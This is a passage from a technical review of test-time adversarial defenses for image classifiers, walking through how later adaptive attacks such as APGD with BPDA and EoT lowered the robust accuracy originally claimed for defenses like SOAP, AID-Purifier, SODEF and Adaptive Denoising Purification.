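The last column counts an image as broken if either attack succeeds. By that count, the Carmon model's apparent gain of 6.3 points disappears. The weakest base model appeared to gain the most, 9.1 points, but only 0.2 points of that gain remain. An attacker also doesn't have to match the defender's computation, because perturbations that defeat the shortened copy's 5 steps mostly defeat 20 steps as well.

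### Anti-Adversary: high confidence and the same mistakes

Anti-Adversary, which Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, raises the model's confidence more directly. It takes the class that the base model predicts for the submitted image and changes the image to make that prediction more certain:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(x+\zeta),\hat y\big), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_k f_k(x).$$

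The defense records $\hat y$, takes two signed gradient steps that lower this loss, and classifies $x+\gamma$. Each step changes every colour value by 0.15, or about 38 levels. The defense applies no projection, so a value can move by up to 76 levels over the two steps, more than nine times the attacker's budget.

A classifier with a single input shows the effect. Let the probability of the positive class be

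$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-100x}},$$

so that the predicted label changes at $x=0$. If $x$ is positive, the defense takes two steps of 0.15 to the right. If $x$ is negative, it takes two steps to the left. The defended classifier therefore returns

$$g(x) = p\big(x+0.3\,\mathrm{sgn}(x)\big).$$

Suppose the correct class is positive, the image starts at 0.02 and the attacker may move it by 0.03. The loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is $-100(1-p)$.

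| Position | $p$ without the defense | Gradient | $p$ with the defense | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.88 | −11.9 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | −26.9 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0.27 | −73.1 | 0.00 | −100 |

The probabilities of 1.00 differ from 1 by less than one part in a trillion, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to 1. An attack that starts at 0.02 therefore has no gradient to follow. An attack that uses only the output probabilities gets no guidance either, because moving from 0.02 to 0.01 doesn't measurably change them. But the image at −0.01 fools the classifier with or without the defense, because the defense does not move the point where the label changes.

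The same holds for a real network as long as the steps are small, since raising the confidence of the leading class keeps it in the lead. Croce and colleagues found that the large steps changed predictions only rarely, and that the effect disappeared with smaller steps.

Alfarra and colleagues tested the complete defense with AutoAttack and reported robust accuracy gains of about 19 points for five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The strongest model rose from 60.5% to 79.2%. The defense seemed even more useful on an ordinary network under a score-based attack with 10,000 queries, where accuracy rose from 4.8% to 72.7%. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, one simple score-based attack needs more queries against the defense, or never succeeds if the defense takes steps at least as large as the attack's. The theorem is about whether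 this attack can find adversarial examples, which exist in either case.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who knows the defense can find an image that fools the base model, and that this image will also fool the defended model. They concluded that the defense's robust accuracy is at least that of the base model. By the same reasoning, it is also at most that of the base model, so the defense adds nothing against this attacker. Alfarra and colleagues called this attacker the least realistic and argued that, between two classifiers with the same worst-case robustness, an owner should prefer the one that better resists attackers without access to the model.

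The advantage depends on the attacker using the scores. RayS, an attack that uses only labels, reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defense, using 10,000 queries per image. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks and got 86.0% in both cases. Because this is close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%, Croce and colleagues suspected that the original tests had used the attacks incorrectly or stopped them too early.

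Even 66.6% overstates the defense's robustness. Attacking the base model using APGD with the cross-entropy loss produced images that reduced the accuracy of both versions to 63.7%. AutoAttack had already reduced the base model's accuracy to about 60.5%, and nearly all of its successful adversarial images should fool the defended model too.

### Contrastive purification

The next two defenses use an extra network to determine how to change the image. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, observed that attacks on a classifier also disrupt a contrastive task that they don't target. In this task, a network has to produce similar features for two altered views of the same image (cropped or recoloured, for example) and different features for views of other images.

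For a pair of views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, with features $z_i$ and $z_j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z_i,z_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(z_i,z_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\cos$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant, 0.2 in the experiments. The sum also includes views of other images, known as negatives. Suppose the two views have a similarity of 0.9, and two negatives have similarities of 0.3 and 0.1. The loss is then 0.07. If an attack reduces the first similarity to 0.5 and raises the others to 0.4 and 0.3, the loss becomes 0.68. No labels are necessary to compute it, so the defender can try to bring it back down.

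Write $L_s$ for the average of this loss over pairs. The defense looks for a repair $r$ that solves

$$\min_{\|r\|_\infty \leq 2\varepsilon} L_s(x+r),$$

with twice the attacker's budget. It starts from random noise, takes 40 gradient steps, projecting after each, and classifies the repaired image with the unchanged base model. A small two-layer network computes the contrastive features from the classifier's own internal features. Mao and colleagues trained this network on clean images only.

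They reported the following results for the Carmon model, using attacks on the base model:

| Attack | Base model | With purification |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 200 steps | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| AutoAttack | 60.2% | 67.8% |

Carlini–Wagner is a gradient attack that raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class relative to that of the correct class. AutoAttack was the strongest attack against the base model but the weakest against the defended one, largely because it returns the clean image when it fails.

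Mao and colleagues did consider an attacker who knows about the purification. Their attack maximizes

$$L_c(x_a,y)-\lambda L_s(x_a),$$

where $x_a$ is the attacked image, $L_c$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ sets how hard the attacker tries to keep the contrastive loss low. The idea is that an image with a low contrastive loss leaves the purifier little to repair. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 and found that higher values reduced the benefit of the defense but also weakened the attack on the classifier. The best choice was $\lambda=0$, the ordinary attack. They called this a "lose-lose situation" for the attacker and used ordinary attacks in their remaining tests.

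An attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the purified image, however much the purifier has changed it. The argument relies on the false assumption that the attacker must keep the purifier from changing the image at all. An image with a high contrastive loss can still fool the classifier after purification, but the penalty in the formula excludes many such images. The attack also never runs the purifier to check whether the classifier mislabels the result.

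Mao and colleagues also offered a theorem that restoring the information in the contrastive task raises an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy. Raising the bound doesn't necessarily raise the actual accuracy. They also assume that the purifier recovers the right solution to the contrastive task, which an attacker can try to prevent.

Croce and colleagues first reproduced the transfer results. They ran AutoAttack on the base model and tested the resulting images on the defended model in batches of 50. Its accuracy was 67.0%, close to the original 67.8%. With a version of APGD that always submitted the highest-loss image, accuracy was 63.9%, which still looked like a gain of 4.5 points over the base model's 59.4%. They then ran APGD on the complete defense, using BPDA for the 40 steps and averaging over 16 random draws. Accuracy fell to 58.4%, a point below the base model.

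To see how much the randomness contributed, they fixed the random seed and repeated the attack without averaging. Accuracy fell to 56.4%. The optimization alone therefore seems to lower accuracy by 3 points, and the random choices recover 2 of those points, or at least make the attack 2 points less effective.

The designers' code takes the negatives from the batch that the attacker has submitted, so an attacker who perturbs the whole batch also controls the images the defense compares against. Because this might have given the attacker an unfair advantage in the evaluation, Croce and colleagues wrote another version that keeps the negatives separate and hides them from the attacker. In this version, purification didn't improve on the base model even under the transferred APGD attack, where the original set-up had shown a gain of 4.5 points. Croce and colleagues do not explain why hiding the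 negatives removed this apparent gain, but the result makes it hard to blame the low accuracy on the attacker's control of the batch.

### AID-Purifier: following a discriminator

A more direct way to undo an attack is to train a network to recognize attacked images, and then change each image until the network no longer does. Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021) took this approach in *AID-Purifier*. Their discriminator $D$ reads features from an early and a late layer of the classifier and estimates the probability that the image is adversarial. The defense solves

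$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon_d} D(x+\delta)$$

by taking signed gradient steps, typically ten, and projecting after each. It then passes the result to the classifier. There is no random start, so the same image always gets the same answer.

A purifier has to give useful directions all the way from an attacked image to a clean one. Hwang and colleagues therefore trained the discriminator on blends. If $\delta$ is an attack on the classifier, a training image is

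$$\hat x = u\,x+(1-u)(x+\gamma\delta),$$

with $u$ drawn at random between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ a constant that scales the attack up, and $1-u$ as the target. An image with a quarter of the scaled perturbation, for example, gets a target of 0.25. The discriminator is small and cheap to run by the standards of purifiers. It took 0.59 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, while PixelDefend took about 40.

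On CIFAR-10, the claimed accuracy under the worst attack rose only slightly, from 51.6% to 52.7% for the adversarially trained base model and from 0% to 1.4% for an ordinary model. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs, it rose from 22.6% to 49.9%.

Most of these attacks targeted the classifier alone. Hwang and colleagues also tried combining the classification loss with the discriminator's output, so that the attacked image would look clean from the start. As with the contrastive defense, the supposedly better-informed attack was no more effective than the ordinary one. Croce and colleagues regard such a result as a sign that the evaluators need a better attack. They used APGD with BPDA on the full defense, with a budget of 12/255 on SVHN and the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes):

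| Dataset | With purifier, transfer attack | With purifier, direct attack | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.0% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.3% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| SVHN | 62.0% | 29.1% | 10.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the defense appears to gain 6.7 points under the transfer attack but loses 5.5 under the direct attack. On CIFAR-100, with a different base model and discriminator, it loses nearly the same amount, 5.1 points, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

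The purifier does help on SVHN. A larger attack, with 1,000 iterations and ten restarts, reduced its accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%, still more than twice the base model's 10.5%. But the base model was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues report that standard adversarial training can produce an SVHN classifier with more than 40% robust accuracy and 86% clean accuracy. In the original tests, the purifier also raised the base model's clean accuracy by 22 points, and a well-trained classifier would not have that many errors to correct. The purifier was compensating for poor training, and retraining the base model would work better than adding the purifier.

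The original evaluation also overstated the base model's robustness, reporting it as 22.6%. Because the figures with and without the defense were both too high, the error is easy to miss when looking only at the reported gain of 27 points. Under the stronger attacks, the gain is 14.5 points.

### SODEF: features that settle at stable points

Kang (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, leaves the image alone and changes what happens inside the model. The defense, SODEF, inserts a layer between the network's feature extractor and its final classification layers. The layer treats the features $z$ as the starting point of a differential equation,

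$$\frac{dz}{dt}=h(z), \qquad z(0)=\text{features of the image},$$

and passes on $z(T)$, the position after a fixed time $T$. The function $h$ is a small trained network. At inference, the feature extractor runs once, a numerical solver follows the equation in small steps up to $T=5$, and the final layers classify the result. Unlike the four purifiers, SODEF has no loss to minimize at test time. The iterative part is the solver.

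The training encourages the features to lie near Lyapunov-stable equilibrium points. An equilibrium is a point where $h(z)=0$, so the features stop moving. It is Lyapunov-stable if features that start close enough to it stay close. Kang also aims for the features of a clean image and a slightly perturbed one to end up in the same place, which Lyapunov stability alone does not guarantee.

The equation $dz/dt=z-z^3$ illustrates the appeal and the limit of this idea. It has stable equilibria at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. Here, 1 stands for the correct class and −1 for a wrong one.

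| Feature at the start | Feature after $T=5$ |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 |
| −0.1 | −1.00 |

If an attack moves the feature from 0.3 to 0.1, the equation removes the disturbance completely. But the equation does not move the boundary at 0, so if the attack moves the feature to −0.1, the equation pushes it further into the wrong class and produces a confident mistake. Stability helps against small changes in feature space, but the attack budget limits changes to the image, and a small change to an image can produce a large change in its features before the equation begins.

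Kang reported that SODEF raised the robust accuracy of a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, from 53.7% to 57.8% with the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and from 59.4% to 67.8% with the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The evaluation ran AutoAttack on the complete defense and also transferred images from the base model. This was more careful than the evaluations of most of the other defenses, but the transferred images were again the ones AutoAttack returns by default, and most of them were clean.

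Croce and colleagues attacked SODEF without needing to differentiate through its equation. They ran APGD on the TRADES model for 100 iterations with each of three losses, keeping the highest-loss perturbation for every image, and counted an image as broken if any of the resulting perturbations fooled SODEF.

| Budget | Base model | SODEF, AutoAttack transferred | SODEF, APGD transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
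| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

They repeated the $\ell_\infty$ test with a much larger base model that has 66.6% robust accuracy on its own. SODEF's claimed robust accuracy with this model was 71.3%. Transferred APGD reduced it to 65.0%, and also counting the images that AutoAttack broke reduced it to 64.2%. SODEF was thus slightly less robust than its base model in all three comparisons, under an attack that ignored the inserted layer. An attack through the differential equation might lower the figures further.

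### How a label-free step can lower robust accuracy

Adding a purifier to an adversarially trained model can make it less robust. Adversarial training only prepares a model for images within the attacker's budget of the original, and the purifier moves the image again after the attack. With Hedge Defense, the final image can be 16 levels away from the clean one, 8 from the attack and 8 from the defense. With contrastive purification, it can be 24 levels away. The classifier's robustness at a distance of 8 does not guarantee robustness at these larger distances.

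The extra distance is harmless if the purifier moves the image back toward the clean one, but the direction of the move depends on an auxiliary loss that the attacker can influence. For example, images might lie along a line measured in colour levels, with the correct class to the right of 0. The attacker can move an image by 8 levels, and the purifier then moves it by 8 in whichever direction lowers the auxiliary loss.

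- **An image at 6.** The attacker moves it to −2 and fools the base model. If the purifier then moves right, the image returns to 6 and the defense has saved it.
- **An image at 10.** The attacker can get it no lower than 2, so the base model alone is robust. But suppose the auxiliary loss points left at position 3. The attacker moves the image to 3, the purifier takes it to −5, and the classifier gets it wrong.

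In the second case, the defender's own step moves the image across the boundary. An attack on an image like this succeeds if the attacker finds just one point within reach where the purifier makes this mistake. The attacker can search for that point by changing 3,072 values instead of moving along a line.

Such places are easy to find if the auxiliary network hasn't been trained to withstand attacks. The contrastive network was trained only on clean images. AID-Purifier's discriminator was trained on attacks, but they targeted the classifier, not the discriminator. Each defense therefore adds a component with little or no adversarial training to a classifier that has had a great deal, and that component determines the direction of the last step. Because Anti-Adversary follows the classifier's own prediction, it avoids this kind of loss but also can't gain anything.

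Whether a defense helps overall depends on how many images it saves and how many it loses. Let $r$ be the base model's robust accuracy, $d$ the share of those robust images that an attack can break once the defense is in place, and $s$ the share of the other images that the defense saves. The new robust accuracy is

$$r(1-d)+(1-r)s,$$

so the defense comes out ahead only if

$$\frac{s}{d} > \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

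For the CIFAR-10 model that AID-Purifier started from, $r$ is 49.3% and the right-hand side is 0.97. To show a gain, the purifier had to save images at almost the same rate as it lost them, and it didn't. For the SVHN model, $r$ is 10.5% and the right-hand side is only 0.12, so a purifier would show a gain even if it lost robust images at eight times the rate at which it saved others.

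## Four defenses built on weak base models

The other four defenses in the 2022 study started from base models with a robust accuracy of 0% to 7.7%, so nearly all of the defenses' robustness had to come from adaptation. Someone who needs a robust classifier could train one adversarially instead, so these defenses should also beat a static, adversarially trained model. Croce and colleagues measured 45.0% robust accuracy for a fairly small model of this kind in their tests of Hedge Defense, and none of the four defenses reached that figure under their attacks.

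### Closed-loop control

Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, treated the layers of a network as successive moments in time. A perturbed image is then like a vehicle that starts slightly off course and drifts further with every layer. The defense steers it back by adding an offset $u_t$ to the activations $x_t$ that enter layer $f_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=f_t(x_t+u_t).$$

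A control engineer would compare the vehicle's position with a planned route. At test time nobody knows which activations the clean image would have produced, so the defense needs a substitute for the route. The designers recorded the activations of 5,000 clean training images at several layers and fitted a function $E_t$ that compresses activations to fewer dimensions and expands them again. It reproduces typical activations well and unusual ones badly. The defense chooses the offsets that minimize the total reconstruction loss:

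$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\|E_t(x_t)-x_t\|_2^2+u_t^{\top}R\,u_t\Big).$$

The second term keeps the offsets small. All offsets start at zero. In each round, the defense runs the image through the network, computes gradients with a backward pass, and updates the offsets. Chen and colleagues used between 5 and 50 rounds.

Suppose there are only two activations, clean images always have a second activation of zero, and the correct class has a first activation above 1. The function $E$ then turns $(a,b)$ into $(a,0)$, and the reconstruction loss is $b^2$. An attack that moves a clean image from $(2,0)$ to $(1.5,\,0.8)$ causes a loss of 0.64. The defense reduces the loss to zero by returning the second activation to zero, which gives $(1.5,\,0)$, in the correct class. If the attack moves the image to $(0.5,\,0.8)$ instead, the same correction gives $(0.5,\,0)$, which also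 has zero loss but is in the wrong class.

Chen and colleagues' own theorem contains this limitation. Split the perturbation into a part $z_\parallel$ that stays among typical activations and a part $z_\perp$ that leaves them. For linear layers that preserve lengths, the squared error after $t$ layers is

$$\alpha^{2t}\|z_\perp\|^2+\|z_\parallel\|^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks with every layer and the second never does. The designers assumed that most of the harm comes from the first. They also tried an existing attack that keeps the image among typical inputs, and found that the perturbation became detectable in later layers, where the defense could correct it. This attack did not take the correction into account either.

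Chen and colleagues reported that their defense raised a normally trained network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 50% with a budget of 2/255, and from 0% to 11% with the usual 8/255. In the same experiments, a static network adversarially trained on PGD attacks did much better, with 74% and 40% at those budgets.

### Why a defense-aware attack was feasible

The designers gave two reasons why a defense-aware attack on closed-loop control would be impractical. First, the attacker would have to find an image with zero reconstruction loss at every layer, so that the defense had nothing to correct. Second, ordinary gradient methods could not be relied on to find such an image, so the attacker would have to search backward through the layers, which would take an extremely large amount of computation.

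The first reason is flawed because an attack can defeat a correction without avoiding it. In the two-activation example, the attack on $(0.5,\,0.8)$ succeeds even though the defense applies a large offset. Croce and colleagues made this objection and added that an attacker can approximate gradients that are hard to compute.

They had to train their own network because the designers had not released one, and they had to search for settings that the paper and code left out. Their version had 89.1% accuracy on clean images and 34.5% under PGD transferred from the base model, where the original paper reported 50%. They then let the defense compute its offsets, held the offsets fixed, and took the gradient of the final forward pass. This is a form of BPDA because it replaces the optimization with a constant in the backward pass.

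| Attack on closed-loop control, budget 2/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, transferred from the base model | 34.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps, with BPDA | 9.5% |
| APGD, 100 steps, with BPDA | 5.6% |

This gradient leaves out how the offsets change with the image, just as the gradient AutoAttack received from Dent left out how the weights change. The incomplete gradient was too weak to reveal Dent's true robustness, but it was enough here, perhaps because the underlying network has so many adversarial examples that even a rough direction leads to one.

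The gap between 34.5% and 50% means that the re-evaluated defense may not be the best version of the original. However, only the attack changed between the 34.5% and 9.5% results, while the network and the number of steps stayed the same. Croce and colleagues didn't test the defense on adversarially trained networks. The original paper did, but only with attacks that ignored the correction. Under PGD, the defense changed the accuracy of that paper's PGD-trained network from 74% to 73% with a budget of 2/255, and from 40% to 46% with 8/255.

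### SOAP: making two views agree

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, trained a classifier on both classification and a label-free task, then used the label-free task to repair images at test time. For the label-free task, they tried image reconstruction, rotation prediction and label consistency. Croce and colleagues evaluated the label-consistency version because it had the best results on CIFAR-10 and needs no extra network at test time.

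Label consistency means that the classifier should give similar scores to two altered views of an image. With $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the alterations, the loss is

$$L_{\text{aux}}(x)=\big\|f(a_1(x))-f(a_2(x))\big\|_2^2 .$$

At test time, one view is the submitted image itself and the other is a flipped and cropped copy. The defense, called SOAP, works as follows:

1. Choose a purification budget.
2. Take five signed gradient steps of 4 levels each that lower the loss, projecting onto the budget after each.
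3. Repeat for eleven budgets in all.
4. Classify the version with the lowest loss.

The defense tries eleven budgets because the defender doesn't know how strong the attack was. Shi and colleagues found that the loss usually stops falling at a budget slightly above the attacker's. The search takes 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification. Shi and colleagues described the extra computation as practically negligible per image, but Croce and colleagues measured an inference time 518 times that of the base model.

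Two views can agree on the wrong answer. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier gives one view scores of $(3,1)$ and the other $(1,3)$. The loss is $2^2+(-2)^2=8$. The purifier can reduce it to zero by giving both views scores of $(3,1)$ or both $(1,3)$, though only one of these gives the correct class.

Shi and colleagues reported 51.02% accuracy under their strongest $\ell_\infty$ attack for the smaller of their two CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 42.1% under PGD for an adversarially trained network of the same type. They computed these attacks on the classifier without purification. They also tried an attack that raised the classification loss while keeping the auxiliary loss low, again without running the purifier. It was less effective than the ordinary attack, as similar attacks were against the contrastive defense and AID-Purifier.

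### Averaging gradients along the purification path

The simplest version of BPDA uses only the classifier's gradient at the final purified image. SOAP can move each colour value by up to 20 levels, so the gradient at the end of that path may be a poor guide to what a change at the start will do. Croce and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over the intermediate images $z_1,\dots,z_N$ that the purifier produces along the way:

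$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=z_j}.$$

For example, suppose the gradients for one colour value at five successive images are +0.4, +0.3, +0.5, +0.2 and −0.1. An attack that used only the final image's gradient would lower the value, while one that used the average, +0.26, would raise it. Following the average pushes the whole path towards a wrong answer. This also makes the defense's choice among the eleven budgets matter less.

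In Croce and colleagues' tests, SOAP had 83.7% accuracy on clean images and 54.5% under the original kind of one-step transfer attack, close to the published figure. APGD with the averaged gradient reduced accuracy to 3.7% after 1,000 iterations. They report no result for the simpler version of BPDA, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the averaging and how much from a long attack on the complete defense.

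### ATLD and a single step away from the attack

The third base model had been through a kind of adversarial training. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*, argued that ordinary adversarial training perturbs each image separately towards the decision boundary and so distorts the overall structure of the data. Their method, adversarial training with latent distribution (ATLD), uses a discriminator that tries to tell from the classifier's last hidden features whether an image is clean or perturbed. During training:

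- The perturbations make the features of clean and perturbed images as easy to tell apart as possible, without using class labels.
- The discriminator learns to tell them apart. It also learns to predict the class.
- The classifier learns to label the perturbed images correctly and to make their features resemble those of clean ones.

At test time the defense uses the discriminator again. Write $D(h(x))$ for its estimate, from the hidden features $h(x)$, that the image carries a perturbation. The defense looks for the change

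$$r^*=\arg\min_{\|r\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon_d}\;\log D\big(h(x+r)\big)$$

and classifies $x+r^*$. Qian and colleagues call this inference with manifold transformation. It takes a single gradient step, with a budget of 16 levels, twice the attacker's. A variant called ATLD+ halves the change when the discriminator is unsure, meaning that its output is between 0.3 and 0.7, which does less damage to clean images.

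Croce and colleagues cite a claimed accuracy of 65.07% under AutoAttack. Another version of the paper reports 70.60% for ATLD+, compared with 44.04% for ordinary adversarial training. Qian and colleagues also tested attacks that combined the classifier's loss with the discriminator's and concluded that the defense remained highly robust.

The base model was much less robust than it first appeared. Its accuracy was 65.40% under the 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack but only 7.7% under APGD with cross-entropy and targeted DLR losses. Because the base model's gradients were misleading, attacking it was also a poor way to generate transfer attacks on the full defense.

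The full defense was easy to attack directly because it consists of one differentiable step. Croce and colleagues used the designers' code and pretrained models, changing the code only to let gradients flow through the purification step. APGD then reduced the accuracy of ATLD+ to 12.6%. The purification step adds about 5 points to the base model's accuracy under attack, while ordinary adversarial training without it would add more than 30.

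### Adaptive Denoising Purification

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, returned to PixelDefend's idea of making an image more typical of the training data. They used a score function, which gives the direction in which the probability density rises fastest:

$$s(x)=\nabla_x\log p(x).$$

A neural network can learn an approximation to it by learning to remove noise from images. Earlier defenses of this type needed very long chains of small random steps. Yoon and colleagues wanted a purifier that worked in a few steps, and proposed Adaptive Denoising Purification:

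1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every colour value, or about 64 levels.
2. Follow the score for ten steps, $x_i=x_{i-1}+\alpha_{i-1}s(x_{i-1})$, with a step size that adapts to the image.
3. Do this ten times with fresh noise, classify all ten results and average the class probabilities.

Each prediction requires 200 passes through the score network, half of them to set the step sizes, and 10 through the classifier.

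Suppose typical values of a single colour follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The score at $x$ is then $(0.5-x)/0.01$. At 0.6 the score is −10, so with a step size of 0.005 the value moves to 0.55. The next step moves it to 0.525, and further steps bring it closer to 0.5. In a real image, following the score can also lead to the wrong place. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a later purification paper, notes that the score can vanish at saddle points of the density, or at spurious points where the learned score is inaccurate.

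The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation and bring the image into the range where the network denoises well. DiffPure later used a similar method with a diffusion model. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that the noise level is a compromise, because too much noise removes the content of the image and too little leaves the perturbation in place.

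### Exact gradients and 200 random draws

Yoon and colleagues had taken more care than the designers of the other three defenses. Under their strongest attack, PGD with both BPDA and EoT, the defense kept 69.71% accuracy. For BPDA, they substituted the identity for the whole purification process. But each step is a forward pass through a neural network followed by a multiplication and an addition, all of which software can differentiate. With only ten steps, the approximation was unnecessary.

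The identity is also a bad approximation here. The true derivative of one step, with the step size held constant, is

$$\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial x_{i-1}}=I+\alpha_{i-1}\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}(x_{i-1}).$$

In the bell-curve example this equals $1-0.5=0.5$, so ten steps shrink a change in the input by a factor of about 1,000. BPDA treats the change as if it were still full size. In a real image the purifier shrinks changes in some directions much more than in others, and an attacker who uses the identity can't tell which changes will remain after purification.

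An exact gradient for one random draw is still unreliable. The added noise is eight times as large as the attacker's budget for each colour value, so a different draw can give a very different gradient. Averaging over $n$ independent draws reduces the random error by a factor of $\sqrt n$, or about 14 for 200 draws. Croce and colleagues ran ten steps of APGD with 200 draws per step, or 2,000 gradient computations per image. They left the calculation of the adaptive step size out of the gradient after finding that including it did not help.

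Accuracy fell to 33.7%. The re-evaluation changed the gradient and averaged heavily in the same attack, so its result doesn't show how much each change contributed. Without the averaging, though, even an attacker with the right formula for the gradient would have followed mostly noise.

### How much robustness is left

The remaining 33.7% accuracy is harder to dismiss than the single-digit results for closed-loop control and SOAP. The classifier had no robustness of its own, and the score network was a published image-generation model from other researchers, trained without adversarial examples. Adding noise and removing it therefore raised accuracy under this attack from 0% to 33.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 86.9%.

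A calculation shows why the noise doesn't protect the classifier completely. For any single colour value, a perturbation of 8 levels is small next to noise of 64. But the attacker can change all 3,072 values in a coordinated way. If every value moves by 8/255, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74,$$

while the noise along that one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.25. The perturbation is about seven times as large as the noise in the direction that matters. The score network has to remove the rest, and an attacker can look for perturbations that it leaves in.

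The true robustness may be lower than 33.7%, because the attack ran for only ten steps, compared with 1,000 steps in SOAP's evaluation. The 0.54-point uncertainty that Croce and colleagues report comes from running the defense five times on the same attacked images, so it doesn't account for the choice of the 1,000 images or the strength of the attack. They also report no test with the random noise held fixed, which might have shown how much of the accuracy depends on the attacker's difficulty in averaging out the noise.

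Even if the figure is accurate, it is 11 points below the 45.0% of the small adversarially trained network, which needs one forward pass per image. The case for continuing with this approach is that a purifier can, in principle, protect an existing classifier that nobody wants to retrain, and a better generative model might remove more of the perturbation.

### Warning signs in the original results

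Several of the original papers contained results that should have prompted stronger attacks. The clearest are in the SOAP paper, where a single gradient step often did more damage than PGD with 20 steps and the same budget. These are its figures for CIFAR-10:

| Label-free task | Network | One step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ResNet-18 | 35.8% | 38.5% |
| Rotation | Wide-ResNet-28 | 51.1% | 51.9% |
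| Label consistency | ResNet-18 | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Label consistency | Wide-ResNet-28 | 64.8% | 53.6% |

The differences in the first three rows are small, but on CIFAR-100 the one-step attack lowered accuracy by 4.6 and 6.1 points more than 20-step PGD for the two label-consistency networks. Without purification, PGD was much stronger: the ResNet-18 in the third row had 22.8% accuracy under the one-step attack and 0.15% under PGD. PGD lost that advantage with the purifier on, probably because its 20 steps fit the perturbation closely to the base model without the purifier.

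In the closed-loop control experiments, a larger perturbation budget didn't help the Carlini–Wagner attack. With the linear version of the defense, accuracy under this attack was 75%, 75% and 76% at budgets of 2, 4 and 8 levels, while accuracy under PGD fell from 50% to 11% over the same range. An attacker with a larger budget can always reuse the smaller perturbation, so a flat result means the attack isn't using the extra budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for small changes that fool the base model, and presumably gained nothing from a larger limit once it had found them.

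ATLD+'s accuracy under PGD fell from 79.8% at 20 steps to 76.7% at 40 and 74.5% at 100, and it was still falling when the designers stopped adding steps. On SVHN, the full ATLD defense was more accurate on images attacked with one gradient step (89.1%) than on clean images (85.9%). Croce and colleagues noticed another sign in the transfer results, where attacks computed on ATLD's own base model were weaker than attacks from a separate, adversarially trained model, although the base model should have been the better match.

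The evaluation in the paper on Adaptive Denoising Purification went wrong with fewer clues. The defense's designers followed good practice by attacking the complete defense and averaging over its randomness. But they also used a substitute gradient that was unnecessary, which an evaluator could have noticed only by checking the defense's steps one by one.

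## Purification with diffusion models

Adaptive Denoising Purification gave an ordinary classifier some robustness, though less than adversarial training does. In May 2022, three months after the study of nine defenses, Nie, Guo and colleagues tried a similar approach with a stronger generative model in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their defense, DiffPure, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained model with the same architecture and no extra training data. Later evaluations have put DiffPure's robust accuracy between 10% and 62%. Some of that spread comes from better attacks, and some from disagreement about how to score a defense that can classify the same image differently on different runs.

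### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model learns to generate images by reversing a process that gradually turns them into noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure instead starts from the submitted image $x_a$, adds noise only part of the way, and then removes it. The first stage is a single formula:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon .$$

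Here $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 at time 0, where the image is unchanged, to nearly 0 at time 1, where it is almost pure noise. The stopping time $t^*$ sets how much noise is added to the image.

The second stage goes back to time 0 in small steps. With a step of length $h$, the noise rate $\beta(t)$ and the network's estimate $s(x,t)$ of the score, each step is

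$$x \leftarrow x+\tfrac12\beta(t)\,h\,\big[x+2s(x,t)\big]+\sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\;z ,$$

where $z$ is fresh noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

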